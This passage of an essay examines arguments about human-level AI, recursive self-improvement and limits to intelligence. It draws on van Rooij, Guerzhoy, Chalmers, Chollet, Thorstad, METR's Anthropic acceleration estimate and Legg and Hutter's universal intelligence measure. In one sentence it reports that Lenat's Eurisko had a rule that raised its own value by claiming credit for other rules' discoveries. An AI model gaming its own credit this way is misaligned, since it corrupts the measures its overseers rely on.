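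5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because assembling the pieces would have to be intractable too. They claim only that nobody can make human-level AI this way in practice, not that it is impossible in principle.

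#### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the error is in the proof's second step. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it labelled strings that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. The method could fail on those strings and still work on people. The proof works only if her method must learn from any data source that a computer can sample quickly, and nobody needs a method that powerful.

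Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. The situations people respond to also have structure, as photographs do. Similarly, no known method quickly solves every possible timetabling puzzle, but schools produce timetables every year.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The same steps then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The steps would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

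To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. A special case that is hard to learn wouldn't necessarily show that machines lack intelligence. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, for instance, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result without the key. The proof would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, only that no one has proved it unlearnable.

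His objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Language models also provide some evidence about the human case, because predicting the next word a person wrote is a way of predicting human behaviour. Ingenia only had to do better than chance, and models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that written text covers a narrow range of situations and that the difficulty appears as situations become more complex. They may be right, but they would need to show this for human situations.

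The proof also concerns imitating human behavior, which machine intelligence does not need to do in order to grow. A chess engine can beat Magnus Carlsen without being able to predict his moves. Even if learning to behave like people were intractable, a machine might still learn to prove theorems or design chips by being rewarded for success.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds a version of the argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language. If producing such beings is intractable, he argues, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or experts are wrong to think that some problems with easily checked answers have no quick solution. He leaves out a third possibility, that Earth may have been an easy case. Intractability describes how the required computation grows across all cases, and Earth is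 only one. He used the same distinction between all cases and a single case effectively against the proof.

### Intelligence in societies and bodies

The arguments so far mostly compare a machine with one person. The Conversation published an essay in February 2026 arguing that this is a category error, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, and groups can outperform their cleverest members. Infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention long before they reason abstractly. On this view, an AI system that passes an exam has matched an ability that was never the main source of human achievement.

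The premise is convincing, and it implies that a machine would have to copy the knowledge people inherit and their habit of criticising and correcting each other's work. Language models have absorbed much of this knowledge, though unevenly, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The essay's claim that AI systems process information in isolation is out of date, as the thousands of agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show. But working alongside other agents isn't enough, since the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made little use of sound criticism.

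Chalmers replies that engineers can give a machine a robotic body and other intelligent systems to live among, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. He accepts that this would take more resources. Machines may not need a society of their own, because they can join the existing one, as Claude did when it worked with Alpöge.

If the social view is right, surpassing human intelligence requires more than surpassing one person. Thousands of people with laboratories, colleagues and a shared literature design today's AI systems, so a machine equal to one good researcher would add only one researcher to those thousands. To replace them all, machines would have to match the whole community. But a program is much easier to copy than a person, so the step from matching one researcher to matching the community may be smaller for machines than the step from individual to community was for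 people.

### What current systems settle

In 2026, machines produced mathematical proofs and a counterexample that the best human mathematicians had looked for and not found. This shows that machines can match human results in at least one intellectual activity. It also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Because mathematics has fixed rules, they could limit the prediction to open-ended situations, and the rejected research papers would support that narrower version for now.

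Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that reject correct answers, which lower scores. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which raises scores. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on a harder successor that included unpublished code, compared with over 70 per cent on the original, though some of that gap reflects the harder problems. Landgrebe and Smith fairly conclude that such faults weaken the case for general intelligence in machines without showing that it is impossible.

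These results show little about inner workings. Van Rooij and colleagues have a strong argument here, because any finite record of behaviour fits many different procedures, as the sorting example showed. Looking inside gives better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues did this and found "spider" as an intermediate step in reasoning between a question and its answer. Their finding is evidence of a similar function, but it does not show whether anything in the brain carries out the step in the same way.

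A machine's mistakes are better evidence of how it works than its successes. A person and a machine that both solve a puzzle may have used entirely different methods, but if a trivial change to the puzzle makes only the machine fail, the two probably work differently. The shortcuts that Beger and colleagues found in the ARC puzzles suggest that today's models often reach human results by methods that people don't use.

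## Whether intelligence can raise itself

An AI system can help design its successor if it is good at designing AI systems, even if it doesn't think like a person. An intelligence explosion would also require each gain in that skill to lead to another. I. J. Good took this second condition for granted, but most of the disagreement about an explosion is over whether it would hold for long enough.

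### Chalmers's amplification premise

Chalmers's third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. This is a stronger claim than Good's point that a more intelligent machine is a better designer. Suppose people build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, and the series will eventually reach AI++.

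The thesis can fail even if more intelligent machines are always better designers. A machine that is 10 per cent better at design might build a successor that is only 5 per cent better, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements.

Chalmers offers a version of the argument for critics who deny that general intelligence exists. It applies proportionality to a single capacity, such as skill at programming AI, and adds that something people care about, such as scientific ability, rises roughly in line with that capacity. This version avoids the objections to a single scale of intelligence, but it requires two claims to be true instead of one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor judges of which research is worth doing, and AI systems might remain so even if they keep getting better at writing AI software.

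Chalmers gives little direct evidence for proportionality. He thinks a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. He argues that Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his case is no evidence about the thousandth improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer, so the example is about design skill and not intelligence. Chalmers could instead use the version of his argument that relies only on design skill, but Turing's machines had no obvious skill at designing anything.

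### What the exponent decides

A simple equation shows how much depends on proportionality:

dI/dt = k × I^p.

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time in years, and dI/dt is the speed at which I rises. The constant k sets the speed at the start, and the exponent p determines how the speed changes as I rises. Doubling I multiplies the speed by about 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by 4 if p is 2. The table starts with I = 1 and k = 1 per year.

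| p | I after t years | I after ten years | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 | 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 years |
| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 | 0.69 years each |
| 2 | 1 ÷ (1 − t) | infinite after one year | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years |

Chalmers's thesis gives p = 1 if each generation takes equally long to design. Solomonoff's argument, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, gives p = 2.

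All three curves grow without bound, so the exponent affects only the speed of growth. Even with p = −1, where progress slows as intelligence rises, I eventually passes every level, though it takes about 5,000 years to reach 100. A ceiling requires a different equation. For example, multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − I/100) would stop growth at 100. The infinity in the last row is not a forecast, since the equation would stop describing any real machine long before then.

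The exponent also depends on the scale. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so measuring the same machines' intelligence by the logarithm gives p = 0. As the Epoch Capabilities Index showed, benchmark results don't favour one scale over the other. Two writers can therefore describe AI progress as linear and exponential without disagreeing about any machine. If p = 2, however, both I and its logarithm become infinite after one year.

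### Recalcitrance and returns to research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the speed of improvement into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that machines do all the design work and that a machine twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5, and if it halves every time intelligence doubles, p is 2. Thorstad notes that in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. As long as people do most of the work, though, optimization power hardly depends on the machines' intelligence, so the feedback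 is weak.

Economists have a version of this that they can try to measure. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort. A standard equation from the economics of growth is:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. Each time research effort doubles, software efficiency can double r times at an unchanged pace.

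Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes less time than the last, but if β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer.

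Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has made the best-known estimates of what would follow. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 for r and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. In their model, returns also fall as software approaches the best possible efficiency. They concluded that full automation of AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten. These estimates are careful guesses. The range for r extends well below and well above 1, so the data behind it don't show whether the process would speed up at all.

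The calculation also assumes that extra AI researchers are useful without extra computers for their experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so adding researchers without adding computing achieves nothing. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing.

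Their first model produced an estimate of about 2.6. Their second model accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. A company with ten times the computing power but models ten times larger can run no more full-scale tests than before. With that change, the estimate fell to about zero. The first estimate is compatible with an explosion on existing computers, while the second all but rules it out, and ten years of data from four companies aren't enough to show which is correct.

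### Whether the designer is a machine or a civilisation

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argues that the ability to design AI lies mainly outside any one person's brain, in mathematics, books, computers and the work of many colleagues. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who spoke a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, could not have designed a computer. No one working alone can build an AI more intelligent than a person, and Chollet expects that no single AI will be able to build one more intelligent than itself.

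He argues that the feedback loop has been running for a long time, because civilisation keeps using its tools to make better tools. But he thinks the result has been linear progress. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Researchers need ever longer training, communication between them gets harder, and when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

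In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answers nearly every paragraph of Chollet's essay. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and in three days surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations. So a single system can sometimes outdo what a civilisation has achieved. He also asks whether each of Chollet's arguments would prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. The argument that intelligence depends on its environment, for example, applies to chimpanzees too, yet humans reached the Moon.

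Yudkowsky disputes the claim that brains are not what holds AI research back. He imagines running researchers' minds a thousand times faster, with computers but no new laboratory experiments. He accepts that they would not progress a thousand times faster, but suggests they would progress fifty times faster. He answers the claim that progress is linear by pointing out that the world economy, a self-improving system with many bottlenecks, has grown exponentially.

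The economy does refute Chollet's general claim that such systems never grow exponentially in practice. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker counterexample, because the rules of Go determine the winner and a computer can play millions of games in a few days, whereas a team designing a large AI system may wait weeks to learn whether one idea works. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hinder a single unified machine. That expectation is a guess, and the thousands of AI agents that companies now run together are closer to an organisation than to a single mind, so they may have some of the same problems.

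### Chiang's compiler and Hall's threshold

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attacked the idea in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. His best example is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. Suppose you have an old compiler that produces slow programs. You write the code for a better compiler, one that produces fast programs, and translate it with the old one. The result is a slow program that produces fast programs. You then use it to translate its own code, and get a fast program that produces fast programs.

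This is real self-improvement, but it works only once. If you repeat the last step, you get the same program again. Further progress requires a new idea about how to write compilers, and the compiler can't supply one. Like Chollet, Chiang thinks human civilisation as a whole is what really improves itself.

The example fits most software of 2021, but it fits less well once a program can come up with ideas about its own design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write programs, test them and build on the best. It made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Chiang's compiler couldn't have found that improvement. But the small overall saving also supports Chollet's point about bottlenecks, since most of the training time went on other things.

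J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-improving AI* (2007), reported that researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that a program could improve itself indefinitely, because every such program had stalled in half a century of attempts. A famous one was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to revise its own rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament two years running, but it needed frequent help from him, and one of its rules rose in value by attaching its name to discoveries that other rules had produced.

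Hall's question is whether there is a level of ability above which self-improvement no longer stalls. A chain of improvements shows how there could be. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.8 further improvements of the same size. One improvement then leads to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5

improvements in all, and the process dies out. If each leads to one or more, the total has no limit. A small difference in ability near that point would make an enormous difference to the outcome, so fifty years of stalled programs don't show that a slightly better one would stall too.

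Human civilisation is some evidence that there is a level of intelligence above which improvement can continue without stalling, and that a large community of people is above it, because science and technology have built on themselves for centuries. That history can't show that progress will never stall, however. A community of machines with all the abilities of those people would presumably be above the level too, but a single machine as able as one researcher might not be.

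### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect the long period of accelerating growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Accelerating growth can fail to continue even when a model fits the past well. A 1960 model that closely fitted the past growth of the world's population predicted an infinite population in 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion.

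Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies put in vastly more labour and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems and not from the people working on them, so machines would face it too.

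The semiconductor figure supports him less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. Since the pace held while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort sustained about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, in proportion to their transistors, progress would have sped up despite the fall in productivity. A feedback loop can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, as long as its output adds to research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

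Real chips did no research. Thorstad also objects to the comparison by pointing out that doubling a chip's transistors doesn't double a computer's intelligence. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing produced at best linear gains in performance.

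Whether growth is "linear" again depends on the scale. The Elo system for rating chess players is designed so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If an engine's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating any fixed opponent rise exponentially. Those odds would meet Thorstad's challenge to his opponents to name a measure that consistently rises exponentially. But neither the rating nor the odds measure how much better the engine has become at designing chess engines, which is the kind of skill amplification depends on.

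His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations take years to build, whoever designs the chips. Chollet's essay makes the same point, and Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. Each argument holds in some cases, and measurements of AI research are needed to tell which holds there.

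### How much AI speeds up research staff

The simplest measurement compares how long people take to do tasks with and without AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, did this in early 2025 with experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

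The tools then improved. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 per cent for programmers from the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. People who rely heavily on AI don't want to take part in a study that may require them to work without it, so the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. For this reason, METR thought the true gain could be much larger.

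Companies have published figures on how much of the research AI systems do. The best known is Anthropic's index, in which AI systems completed 26 per cent of the work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, AI systems at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of tasks in Anthropic's data and completed none with full autonomy. These figures don't measure how much faster research becomes. Relieving people of 26 per cent of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast if their time were the only constraint, but the gain could be close to nothing if they mostly wait for experiments to finish.

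OpenAI published how often its systems finished internal research tasks without help. Naam reports that they completed 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, and that their success rate was 80 per cent on tasks of about fifteen minutes. Benchmark scores had suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed that often on tasks of about four hours. The two sets of tasks differ, as Naam says, but research inside a company is evidently much harder for AI systems than the benchmarks are. An agent that succeeds at 86 per cent of short tasks would complete ten in a row only 22 per cent of the time if it never noticed its mistakes. OpenAI's systems can finish jobs that take days, but people often have to step in.

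### METR's measurement at Anthropic

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version, however, gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure might be higher.

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and is the closest look outsiders have had at AI's effect on AI research.

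METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the current pace on well-specified tasks was about double, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

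METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right, AI would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers rather than working alone.

In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May it had already criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey, finding the sample too small and the questions too coarse (METR, 2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, however. If half the work goes twelve times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, doesn't speed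 up, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast.

According to Infobae, METR itself gives two reasons to treat the estimate cautiously. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when the analysis is done differently, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

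Outsiders also can't check the most important step. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

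The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is hard to see from outside because it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. From the public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

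An acceleration is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or curved trends better predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models had driven it. People had invented a better way to train models, which can raise the pace whether or not AI does any of the research. So METR's guess of 80 per cent matters as much as its estimate of the pace.

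### Why the forecasts disagree

If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays the same, progress is faster but still linear. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising because of what the machines have already achieved. METR's figure covers only one year, while the dispute is about what happens over a longer period, so Thorstad's objection to the example of Turing applies to this figure too.

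Naam, writing in September, before METR's report, estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would mean each improvement now leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 of another, so the whole chain adds up to at most 1.25 times the first improvement. He still expects very fast progress, and superhuman systems in fields where a computer can check the answers, but no runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

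The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. Their economic model of recursive self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This can't settle what happens when AI does the research, because the price of research effort might then fall quickly.

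The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. He argues that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that a computer can check the results in both. AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and by his count an automated researcher that never slept would do about fifty times as much in a week. The comparison with mathematics fits parts of the work, such as making a program run faster. It fits less well for deciding which experiments to run, which takes the kind of judgement that the research agents lacked. Checking a result is also slow and expensive when it needs a large training run.

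Some of the field's most senior people take the possibility of rapid change seriously. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, published a paper with more than a dozen others, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They noted that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. These extrapolations assume that reliability on long tasks will keep rising as it has on benchmarks, and OpenAI's fifteen-minute figure is a reason to doubt that.

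Part of the disagreement is about words. People who say recursive self-improvement has begun and people who deny it may be describing the same facts, because the term has several meanings. Naam counts five, from AI making human researchers more productive to a runaway process, and recommends a longer guide to the term by the economist Tom Cunningham. METR's report is strong evidence for the mildest of the five but weak evidence for the strongest.

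The rest comes from numbers that nobody has measured well. In the two examples from the equation for returns to research, r is 1.2 and 0.8. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace by 7 per cent in the first case and lowers it by 10 per cent in the second. After ten doublings, the pace is twice its starting value in the first case and about a third of it in the second. But after one doubling the two cases are hard to tell apart, and an estimate as uncertain as METR's, which runs from 1.3 to 3, can't distinguish them.

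Both cases also assume that a shortage of computing for experiments doesn't hold back the AI researchers. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. A company could test the assumption by holding its research computing constant for a year while its AI systems improved, and recording whether research sped up. Leading developers are unlikely to do this while their competitors are buying more computers.

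## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

For most purposes, the level of any upper limit on intelligence matters more than whether one exists. A self-improving system can improve faster and faster for years and still reach a limit. If that limit is just above the human level, machines will end up a little better than the best people, but if it is very far above, it will hardly affect anyone's plans.

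### The room above the human brain

The brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. Scientific American's 2011 article *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several. The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. A bigger brain needs more food, and signals take longer to cross it, over 100 times longer in an elephant than in a honeybee. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Thinner fibres would save space and energy, but the tiny valves that produce nerve signals sometimes open by accident, and a thin fibre has so few valves that these accidents can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred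 times a second.

Machines have much looser limits than brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres a second, and optical cables carry signals more than a million times faster. Evolution can only modify existing parts, whereas engineers can discard a design and start again.

Evolution is unlikely to have stopped at the highest possible level of intelligence, because natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners leave descendants on the food available. People also began building civilisations fairly soon, in evolutionary terms, after their brains became capable of it, so their intelligence is probably closer to the minimum needed for civilisation than to the maximum possible. Some people are far better at mathematics than others with brains of about the same size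 and design, so at least the ordinary human level isn't the maximum.

The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth points to some evidence that intelligence has an upper limit. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look quite different, but their circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Since separate lines of evolution arrived at the same design, there may be little left to improve. But this limit would apply to neurons, and engineers can build machines from other materials.

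So there is very probably room above the human level, but none of this shows how much. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far beyond it.

### Getting above the human level

Intelligence above the human level matters only if someone can build a machine that reaches it. Chalmers defended his extension premise, the step from human-level AI to something more intelligent, by arguing that people could soon improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Walsh questioned whether this was likely. He wrote that better learning algorithms had come slowly and with much effort, and that an algorithm often reaches a level on a task beyond which no adjustment helps. People also find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at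 learning.

This objection is stronger against machines that improve themselves than against extension, where people can make the improvements. Walsh credited the advances of his time largely to bigger datasets and bigger networks, which is close to the second of Chalmers's two routes. He also expected machines to pass the human level within 30 or 40 years, even if programmers had to do much of the work painfully by hand. He doubted that runaway growth would follow.

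A more specific worry is that there is no reason to expect a system that learns by imitating people to surpass them. Developers can avoid this problem where a computer can check the answers, as they did in Go and mathematics. In open-ended work, the only examples of good judgement may be human ones, so the extension premise is still a forecast there.

### A measure with a maximum

Whether a ceiling exists at all depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

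Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. The sum (Σ) covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could work out.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
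- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra digit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only three environments, and their shortest programs were 0, 10 and 110.

| Program | K | Weight | Agent's score (V) | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
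| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

This agent's universal intelligence is 0.6. An agent with perfect scores would get 0.875.

The total can't exceed 1, however many environments there are, because Legg and Hutter use a type of computer on which no program is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose a program is written by tossing a coin for each digit. The chance that the digits begin with 0 is a half, with 10 a quarter, and with 110 an eighth, and these are the weights in the table. The digits can't begin with two different programs, so the chances of all possible programs add up to at most 1. Each score is also at most 1, so the weighted total is too.

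The real maximum is lower, because no agent can succeed everywhere. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, you get the note. After twelve rounds the intelligent answer is obviously yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who says it. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, does best on average but would still fail in a case like this. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

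By this definition intelligence has a maximum, so the fifth assumption is false. This matters less than it sounds, because whether there is a maximum depends on the scale. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score on any benchmark stops at 100 per cent, but its capability rating has no upper limit. One could rescale universal intelligence in the same way, by counting how many times an agent has halved its distance from the maximum. That count can rise without limit, although the agents are the same.

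Nobody can use the formula to measure how close people are to the maximum, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula also ignores time. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that makes a move after a second of thought gets the same score as one that makes the same move after a century. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can calculate quickly. That would make the measure more practical, but it would still have a maximum.

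### Chollet's optimum

In March 2026, Chollet argued in a series of posts, which Noahpinion quotes, that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people wrongly imagine it as something like height, which can always increase. By his definition, intelligence converts experience and prior knowledge into skill. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, where more polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He wrote that clever people aren't quite at the optimum yet. Machines will also have other advantages, he wrote, such as speed and perfect memory, but people can get most of these from external tools.

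Learning efficiency has a limit, as a guessing game shows. Someone has chosen one of 1,000 equally likely rules, and a player may ask only yes/no questions to find it. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 rules, so no player, however intelligent, can be sure of finding the right one with fewer than ten questions. A player who needs twelve could save at most two questions, while one who needs 500 could save as many as 490. Nobody has measured how close people come to the limit in ordinary learning, partly because nobody knows how many possibilities a person starts with.

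In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, which suggests that the median person isn't at the optimum. But Astra had far more training.

In the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from few examples, but argues that this holds only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. By the no-free-lunch theorem, he says, every optimum is relative to a class of problems. He also disputes the point about tools. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you still have to think about them roughly seven at a time, and you may miss a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from thousands of interactions that nobody could hold in mind at once.

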